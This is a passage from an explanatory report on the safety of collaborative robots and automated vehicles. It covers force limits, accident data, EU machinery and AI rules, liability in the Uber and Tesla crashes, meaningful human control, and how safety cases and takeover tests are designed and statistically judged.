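| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand pinned to the fixture | 280 N, falling to 140 N within half a second | 75 N/mm | Treated as immovable | 0.26 m/s |

A robot's blow does less harm to a hand that is free to move than to one that is pinned, because the free hand absorbs some of the impact by moving. An integrator who leaves a hand-sized gap between tool and fixture may therefore be able to run the arm faster than one who only adds padding. In early crash tests by Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, blunt impacts at up to about 2 m/s produced low scores for serious head injury when the head was free to move, but a heavy robot could severely injure someone it clamped.

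A contact can exceed the pressure limit even when its force is acceptable. A force of 140 newtons spread over 1 cm² produces a pressure of 140 newtons per cm², which is below the limits for the hand of about 190 to 300 newtons per cm². The same force on a metal edge with a tenth of that area produces 1,400 newtons per cm². After this initial calculation, the integrator has to measure force and pressure on the finished installation, with the real tool and part.

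ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the 2025 edition also adds a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. Buyers can use the results to compare bare arms, but not arms fitted with a tool such as a screwdriver.

### What accident records contain

Most recorded accidents involve conventional industrial robots, and many happen when someone goes inside the guards. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a die-casting operator who died in 1984 after being trapped between the back of a hydraulic robot and a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. US investigators thought he had gone past the safety rail, apparently to clear scrap metal.

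*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which a robot injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of these deaths, and in most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Non-fatal injuries are often to the hand. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites US injury data in which pinching and finger amputations are common with stationary robots.

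None of these counts is a rate per robot or per hour of exposure, so they can't show whether a shared workspace is safer than a fenced one. They do show that a fence mainly protects people whose work keeps them outside it. A technician looking for an intermittent fault may need to watch the arm move from close by, and will do so unsafely if the design provides no safe way.

A 2006 study for Germany's accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least temporarily. Bypassing is too common to blame on individual workers, who usually do it because a guard slows them down or stops them from seeing the work. The Machinery Regulation requires guards to be hard to bypass, to obstruct the view as little as possible and, where possible, to allow maintenance without removal. The last two requirements may prevent more bypassing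 than a stronger lock would. For work that doesn't need power, the technician should isolate the robot and fit a personal padlock, so that nobody can restart it from outside.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting motor power to a fixed arm applies its brakes and locks its joints. A wheeled robot with a stable base can also stop this way. A two-legged robot will topple if its joints lock mid-step and collapse if they go limp.

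The danger to someone nearby is considerable. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall fell like a rigid pole, its head would be moving at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

when it hit the floor. This is about 13 times the permitted speed for the arm that might strike a chest in the earlier example. A robot that crumples would hit less hard, but anyone within its height could still be under it.

Machinery engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes the power immediately, Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power, and Category 2 stops it but leaves the power on. A humanoid normally needs Category 1, so that it can move into a stable posture, such as kneeling, before the motors switch off. The Machinery Regulation allows this, because an emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements.

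However, kneeling requires the motors, battery and balancing software to keep working after someone presses the stop button, and a failure in one of them may be the reason for pressing it. If kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time, and a robot that loses its balance at the end can reach another 1.7 metres. The separation needed is therefore 4.9 metres before any allowance for detection or sensor error, which is more than many factory aisles can offer. Until manufacturers can show that the kneeling movement works after a fault, a fence or an overhead tether is a better safeguard than a scanner. Rescuers also need a way to free someone who is trapped under the robot or held by it.

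No published ISO standard covers factory robots that must actively keep their balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap, and ISO describes its subject as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether on legs or wheels. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national bodies review the text.

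Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says that development of ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Its draft excludes use in freezers, use underground and the handling of loads such as molten metal. A humanoid working among customers in a shop would also fall outside its industrial scope. ISO has a separate working draft for other industrial mobile robots. A buyer who is told before publication that a humanoid "meets ISO 25785-1" should ask which draft it meets and how the robot responds if someone presses stop while it is carrying a box downstairs.

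### What the Machinery Regulation asks for

From January 2027, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" as well as faults. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

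The requirement to prevent hazardous changes protects workers more than a log does, because a log helps investigators but doesn't warn the worker standing next to an altered robot. ISO 10218-1:2025 also covers cybersecurity, but according to The Robot Report, only where it affects the safety of industrial robots.

For machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, the Machinery Regulation forbids actions beyond the defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. Suppose the bolt-tightening arm learns to work at 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. With the same braking force, the separation distance it needs rises from 2.09 to 2.57 metres, so the protective zone is now 48 cm too short even though nothing has broken. The speed limit therefore has to be in a separate safety controller that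 the learning software can't alter.

Some machine-learning safety functions will also need approval from an independent body. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) applies this requirement to any machinery that uses machine learning for safety, but the category it describes refers to "self-evolving behaviour". A person detector that is trained once and not updated afterwards doesn't clearly fit. Its manufacturer should settle the question with the assessment body early, because an unexpected assessment could delay the product.

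The rules for autonomous mobile machinery require the machine to operate in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A remote supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when carrying out the supervisor's orders, and it must not run if the supervisory function is inactive.

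This fits the factory carts well, since their scanners, not the supervisor, prevent collisions at close range. But one sentence allows remote actions only when the supervisor can see the working area and the protective devices function. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the camera fails, when the supervisor might most want one. A sensible design would make the carts stop themselves if the supervisor loses the view.

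The European Union also requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and to reduce psychological stress from working near machines. The first requirement makes much of Bainbridge's argument a duty for designers. A manufacturer would be unlikely to comply if it had one person watch a wall of camera images for the rare cart that behaves oddly.

### No postponement, but one important amendment

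Industry groups tried to delay parts of the regulation. In January 2026, CECIMO warned in its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* that companies might interpret some requirements differently because those requirements overlap with other new laws. IBF Solutions reports that industry wanted the tampering rules to start on 11 December 2027, together with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI rules to be delayed by at least 24 months.

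Lawmakers had granted neither request by late July. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the changes up to 27 July 2026, and none of them changes the start date of 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the latest amendment gives the same date.

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves most of the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers can meanwhile use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to support a claim of conformity.

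This leaves a gap of up to 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that machinery will lack equivalent AI-specific obligations during the gap, giving the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) in effect counters that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

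The regulation does have rules for such systems, so Social Europe goes too far if it means that there are none. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But that duty may not apply if the forklift's detector does not change after training, and the current text has no specific rule on whether the training images must include people stepping out from behind boxes. A factory buying such a forklift in 2027 can require both the records and those images in the contract.

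## Assigning legal responsibility for control and oversight

If that forklift hits a colleague, investigators can quickly identify the worker who was supervising it. It takes longer to find the engineer who chose the training images, or the manager who gave one person six trucks to watch. Frank Flemisch and colleagues wrote their consistency rule for designers, under which nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The rule is also a useful test of a judgment or statute, which passes if the party held responsible for the harm had the ability and authority to prevent it.

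### Who took the blame in Tempe

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over the Uber crash in Tempe. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

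*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used the case as an example before anyone knew whether the driver would face charges. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her older examples come from power stations and aircraft. At Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the core, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

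In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Similarly, the manufacturer of a Level 3 car that gave the full ten seconds' notice could blame the driver for a crash just afterwards, even if many drivers need longer to take over.

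Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, reporters blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a well-publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

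The Tempe driver only partly fits the description. She had a brake pedal, the authority to use it and probably enough time, but she was streaming a television show, so she deserved some of the blame. But before the crash, Uber had the authority to introduce the safeguards it added later, such as a second employee and working emergency braking. Under the consistency rule, the company should have carried at least as much responsibility as the driver. It is much easier to prove what one person did on camera than to prove a crime by a company in which many people shared the decisions.

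### The Florida verdict against Tesla

Civil courts can divide fault for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

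In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla appealed, and the victims' side told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and was still asking the court to vacate the verdict in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

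According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The effect of that limit would depend on whether the court multiplies Tesla's share of the compensation or the full amount. Three times Tesla's share is about $129 million, which would cut the total from $243 million to $172 million. Three times the full compensation is $387 million, which is more than the punitive damages awarded, so the limit would change nothing.

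The jury's division of fault seems reasonable under the consistency rule. McGee could have stopped the car at any moment, and Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads with stop signs, which the system was not designed to handle, or checked more strictly that drivers were watching. But this was one jury, and two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

### Meaningful human control

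A jury decides who pays after a crash, while the idea of "meaningful human control" is meant to help designers ensure beforehand that somebody can fairly answer for what a system does. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis and extended it to self-driving cars. They argue that having a person present, or even able to press a button, isn't enough, and that the system must meet two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

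*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It correctly classified the photographs it was given, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

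*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

The Florida crash is a good test of both. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) sorts a driver's reasons into four levels. The table applies these levels to the approach to the junction.

| Level | A reason at the junction | Did the car respond? |
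|---|---|---|
| Moral | Obey the stop sign and protect the people beyond it | No |
| Strategic | Arrive safely | No |
| Tactical | Slow down for the junction | No |
| Operational | Follow the lane and the driver's foot | Yes |

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same pattern with an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, in which a car responds perfectly to each immediate reason to slow or merge but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The paper also reports an argument that only good reasons count, not whatever happens to move the driver. McGee's foot signaled the car to keep going, but he had no good reason to run the stop sign.

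Tesla could reply that an ordinary car would have run the stop sign too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would judge the driver and the car together. An ordinary car responds to stop signs through its driver, and Autopilot was supposed to work the same way. The disagreement is then about whether Tesla could reasonably expect a driver using Autopilot to keep watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers need psychological evidence before they expect this of drivers, and the evidence on how well people supervise automation is not encouraging.

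The car's behaviour traces to McGee if he knew that it would not stop and that he was responsible. But if he overestimated the car, while engineers who knew its limits assumed that the driver was responsible, nobody met both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. The appeal depends partly on what McGee understood, since the victims' side argues that he was misled.

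### Can anyone measure it?

The usual objection to meaningful human control is that engineers can't test for it as they test brakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that whether a system has it depends on moral choices about which reasons are "relevant", whose reasons they are, and how much responsiveness to them is "sufficient". They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

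Later researchers have tried to make the idea more concrete. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties to look for:

- The designers define the conditions in which the system may morally operate and keep it within them.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and the situation.
- The people have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
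- Each action links to a person who is aware of being responsible.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) turned the last three into questions for 24 drivers in a simulator. The car overtook other vehicles at 50 km/h and, once in each automated run, steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In some runs, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, while in others the automation gave up control whenever the driver applied more than a slight force.

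Drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering with the automation. When their steering conflicted with the automation's, they felt that the car understood them less. But drivers who reacted more slowly gave higher ratings for having sufficient control, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They may have reacted late because they felt safe or, as the researchers warn, the study may have been too small and its participants too alike. In either case, a manufacturer shouldn't use drivers' feeling of control as evidence that they are in control.

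Other researchers test the machine's behaviour directly. *CARE-Drive* (2026) checks whether the decisions of driving models that process images and language change when someone gives them explicit human reasons. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) scores possible paths against reasons such as obeying the law, with adjustable weights and a term that discourages ignoring anyone affected. A tester could similarly simulate the approach to the Florida junction with and without the stop sign. If the car behaves identically in both cases, it isn't tracking that reason. Such tests can expose a failure, but somebody still has to choose the reasons and weights, and a manufacturer should not choose them alone.

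### Duties in Britain, Germany and the United States

The table compares who answers for a car that is driving itself.

| Party | Great Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but must take over on request | Legally the driver; may look away but must stay ready | Varies by state |
| Manufacturer | Answers to the regulator for how an authorised car drives | Must meet technical and security duties; liable for defects | Liable for defects under state law |
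| Owner or keeper | Must insure the car and keep it roadworthy | Liable for injuries without fault, up to a limit | Varies by state |
| Company or person overseeing a driverless car | Needs an operator's licence | Technical supervisor; liable if negligent | Varies by state |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 most clearly separates the person in the seat from responsibility for the driving. When an authorised feature is engaged, that person becomes a "user-in-charge". SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a user-in-charge can claim immunity for offences arising from how the vehicle is driven, and that a vehicle without one must have a licensed operator.

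SHMA describes the company behind the authorised car, usually its manufacturer, as "primarily responsible for the offences". If the car speeds, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right or suspend the authorisation, but a prosecutor would not charge the company with speeding. Hiding safety information from the regulator, however, is a crime.

The immunity generally ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, so that period must be long enough for drivers who are slow to respond. If 15% of people take longer than ten seconds to respond to a request with no obvious urgency, a ten-second period would expose that 15% to prosecution for what happens after it ends.

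Most of this is not yet available to drivers. CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The consultation on how to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which covered ten draft safety principles, closed on 9 September 2026. The rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving start on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*). They address the kind of misunderstanding that the victims' side alleges in Florida.

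Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, whoever activates an automated function remains the driver. They may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when circumstances make it obvious that they should. The law presumes that a driver involved in an injury was at fault, but the driver can rebut this. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system and when it requests a takeover. These records can support a truthful driver's account.

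Crash victims in Germany can usually claim compensation from the keeper, the person who has the vehicle for their own use. The keeper is liable even without fault. When an automated function caused the harm, the limit for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice the ordinary limit. This liability violates the consistency rule if the keeper could not have prevented the crash. But its purpose is to compensate the victim, not to blame the keeper, and compulsory insurance spreads the cost. Insurance can't spread the burden of a criminal conviction, so the rule matters much more in criminal law.

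US states differ on who legally counts as the driver of an automated vehicle. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for traffic-law purposes, while Florida deems the system itself the operator. Software can't pay a fine, so someone in Florida must still identify the company behind the system. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. States are also writing rules for driverless lorries amid public wariness and litigation (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

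Congress is considering national rules for automated vehicles. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, and it advanced 12 to 11 that month (Fox News, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A draft required manufacturers to produce a safety case covering hardware, software and operating conditions (FenderBender, *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues*, 2026). The bill as introduced would stop states from banning automated driving systems and give manufacturers 30 days after a serious crash to report it, or ten days after they learn of it (FreightWaves, *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*).

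A separate bill for commercial vehicles has broader support. Despite its title, Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* describes a committee vote of 62 to 2 in May, not a vote of the whole House. The bill would require a person on board when a driverless vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children, and a fallback driver in the driver's seat at Level 3. Manufacturers would have to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. This standard could be easier to meet than Britain's, which is based on a careful and competent driver, because human-driven vehicles include those with drunk or distracted drivers.

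### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

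These requirements come close to the consistency rule, but much depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. A company might warn its staff about automation bias and count that as compliance. In the Victor experiments, explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent crashes. A regulator should therefore want test evidence that overseers catch errors.

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, which are instead covered by the EU's type-approval laws. The Act requires the European Commission to take Article 14 and related requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws, so carmakers may eventually have similar duties. Since the 2026 amendments, much the same is true of machinery, which is covered by the Machinery Regulation.

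The amendments also delayed the duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date could apply to a robotaxi company, though not to its cars, because the listed uses include software that evaluates workers. If the company used AI to score its remote agents, it would have to provide human oversight of the scoring.

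### When an attacker caused the harm

Suppose the attacker with the stolen staff login sends false takeover requests to 10,000 Level 3 cars, and a lorry hits one that has stopped in a live lane. The attacker is legally and morally responsible, but the police may never find them, and few attackers could pay compensation, so the injured people will have to seek it from someone else.

In Britain, people harmed in an accident caused by an automated car would normally claim from the car's insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay if the car was driving itself, without anyone having to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer should also have to pay if a false request caused the accident, because the car stops itself. It might not have to if an attacker was steering, since the Act's original definition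 of "driving itself" excludes a vehicle that an individual is controlling. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence, covers both insurance and cybersecurity, so the government could use it to settle the point.

In Germany, a person harmed by a hacked car could claim against its keeper. The keeper might argue that the attack was force majeure, or that the attacker used the car without permission, which can transfer liability to the attacker. Neither argument fits hacking well, and accepting either would leave the victim worse off because of something they could not have prevented.

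The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives victims a stronger claim against manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. If a defect and an attacker together caused the harm, the attacker's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

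A successful attack doesn't prove a defect, because no car can resist every attack. The victim has a good case if one stolen password was enough to reach 10,000 cars, but a weaker one if the attacker also had to deceive a second employee and falsify traffic data. When a victim lacks technical evidence, the directive lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose it, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update, even if the car was secure when it was sold. An owner who carelessly ignored the update may receive less compensation.

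Responsibility for a robot may move to the integrator. Under the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer. A firm that connects a robot to the internet and removes a safeguard in the process can't assume that the maker will be liable for an attack.

American victims would usually rely on state product liability law, under which a manufacturer may be liable for a foreseeable crime by someone else. A claim is harder without an injury. Jeep owners sued Fiat Chrysler over the flaws Miller and Valasek exposed, arguing that they had overpaid for vulnerable cars. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the owners had not shown enough evidence of overpayment to bring the case.

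In all these countries, the driver's legal position depends heavily on the car's records. If an attacker blocks a takeover request and alters the log to show that the car issued it, the driver will appear to have ignored a warning. Manufacturers should therefore store handover records where neither the driving software nor anyone who breaks into it can change them.

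## Testing the human and machine together and monitoring them in service

Trustworthy handover records help a court establish who was in control when a car crashed. Before the car goes on sale, an assessor has to judge whether its division of control is acceptable. The assessor may work for an approval authority, an outside engineering firm or a separate department of the manufacturer. The main document is usually a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

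### A small safety case

For example, a Level 3 car might drive itself on motorways at up to 120 km/h and prompt the driver to take over at roadworks. The manufacturer's main claim is that roadworks create no unreasonable risk, whether or not the driver takes over. Three narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who does nothing is safe | The car detects the closed lane early enough to stop by itself | Track tests of detection range and braking | Following drivers notice a car slowing in its lane |
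| A driver who takes over does not make matters worse | The car slows early and keeps control until the driver is attentive | Surprise takeovers by ordinary drivers | Owners behave like the test drivers, even after months without a request |
| No single fault or attack disables both the request and the stop | Separate controllers with separate power supplies handle them | Injected faults and simulated attacks | Technicians never connect both controllers to the same infected laptop |

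If an assumption in the last column is false, the claim fails even if all the test results are correct. The assessor can find the most important assumptions by imagining a driver who does nothing, then one who acts late, then one who does the wrong thing. If the car can stop safely while its driver is asleep everywhere in its operational design domain, the case relies little on the driver. If roadworks just beyond a bend leave too little distance to stop, the case relies on the driver there. The manufacturer then has to lower the car's speed before bends, exclude such roads, or show that drivers cope with those roadworks.

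Assessors have little guidance on how much evidence about people to demand. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports the same gap in aviation. Specialists know that crews do not always react as designers expect, but the industry has no well-established document on how to validate those expectations. After the 737 MAX crashes, the authorities asked two SAE committees to address the problem, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project note from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that no current method connects the behaviour required of a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify. The note is a research proposal, and researchers have reason to describe the problem they propose to study as unsolved, but the aviation evidence is consistent with its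 claim.

An assessor should also consider what the system loses when it relies less on people. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A test that counts only human errors would miss how pilots improvise when no procedure applies.

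### From the desk to the road

Testing should start with methods that put nobody in danger. In a *desk walk-through*, the designers, a security engineer and a driver who has never seen the design go through the roadworks scenario second by second. They ask what the driver can see, would believe and could still do. This may take only a day and could reveal that the takeover chime sounds like the low-fuel chime, but it can't measure how fast anyone reacts.

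A *simulator* can expose dozens of people to the same dangerous event. It is well suited to comparing options, such as a seven-second warning and a ten-second one, and to finding situations that confuse drivers. Its weakness is that participants know they can't get hurt.

On a *test track*, drivers feel real steering forces and see a real obstacle, usually a soft dummy. The failure should surprise them after a long period of faultless driving, as in the Victor experiments. A staff member with a second brake pedal can protect the participant, but should intervene only when a collision is otherwise certain. The team must count that intervention as a failure.

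*Supervised road trials* put the car in ordinary traffic and show how often it requests help. The safety drivers are trained, paid and expecting trouble, so their takeovers are poor evidence of how customers would take over. The trial's safety also depends on these drivers' supervision, and after the Tempe crash no company has an excuse for running a trial without real-time attention monitoring and working emergency braking.

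In a *staged rollout*, the manufacturer might release the feature to 500 cars with a reduced top speed, then to 5,000, then to everyone. If each car makes one urgent request a month, the first 500 will produce 1,500 requests in three months, more than most experiments produce. The manufacturer should decide beforehand which results would halt the expansion. A rollout can refine an estimate, but the manufacturer should already have evidence that the car can stop without its driver, because other road users never agreed to take part.

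### Finding people who don't know what is coming

Test participants should resemble the people who will use the product. The BMW simulator study used the company's own young staff, a reasonable sample for studying takeover times but a poor basis for approving a car. A better sample would include older drivers, people whose glasses interfere with the gaze camera, and people who rent cars without reading the manual. Tests of a factory robot would include cleaners and agency workers.

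Recruiters can describe the experiment as a study of motorway driving. The consent form should say that unexpected events may occur, without saying what or when, and an ethics committee should approve the plan. Afterwards, staff explain the deception and ask participants not to tell others. Some drives should contain no event, or participants will learn to expect one near the end.

Each person can be surprised only once. Practice makes drivers faster, so the team should analyse later attempts separately.

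Faults and attacks need joint tests because an attack can remove the warning that makes a fault manageable. Suppose the car's camera can fail and an attacker can falsify the display:

| | Display is correct | Display falsely shows normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| Camera works | Ordinary drive | Attack alone |
| Camera fails | Fault with a warning | Fault with no warning |

A safety team testing only the camera fault and a security team testing only the false display could both report a pass, even though drivers fail when the two occur together. The security engineers should time the attack for the worst moment, such as during the last few hundred metres before the cones. The team should not average this worst-case result with results for random faults. The test car should have no connection to other vehicles, and a physical switch should cut off the false signals.

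### What 300 successes prove

The team should set the pass criteria before the first drive. A failure might mean touching an obstacle, leaving the lane or forcing another car to brake hard. If a participant never responds, that also counts as a failure. If the engineers change the design after a failure, they need to recruit new participants and restart the count.

Suppose 300 drivers each face one surprise and nobody fails, which is about the evidence that a C1 controllability rating needs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

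p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of 1% is weak support when failures can kill. A fleet that makes 5,000 urgent requests a year could have 50 failures a year without contradicting the test. Deaths are rarer than failures, so their rate is harder to establish. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A manufacturer can't run a test that large with volunteers, so it has to add protection that doesn't depend on the driver. Automatic braking that fails once in 1,000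 cases would cut the 50 failures a year to one every 20 years, provided that it doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the driver.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good designs. A car with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the target, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Allowing one failure in 473 trials gives the same 1% bound, and this car would pass about 76% of the time. The team must choose that rule before testing begins.

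The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty people who each complete ten trials don't provide 300 independent results, because someone who misunderstands the alert may do so every time. In the extreme case, where each person always behaves the same way, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound is 9.5%. If no trial fails, there is no way to tell from the results how close the test is to that extreme.

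Results from one group may not apply to another. Suppose younger drivers fail once in 1,000 cases, while drivers over 70, who make up a fifth of buyers, fail once in ten. A test of 300 younger drivers would have a 74% chance of showing no failures, yet buyers as a whole would fail about 2% of the time. Testing the groups separately solves this, but bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 300 people in each group.

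### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle law. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement behind the UN regulation voted on it, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a separate 1998 agreement.

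*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the draft technical regulation. The last column suggests how an assessor could apply each duty to the people involved.

| Duty | What the manufacturer does | What to check about people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Manages safety from development to use on the road, with internal and external audits | Whether someone owns each assumption about drivers |
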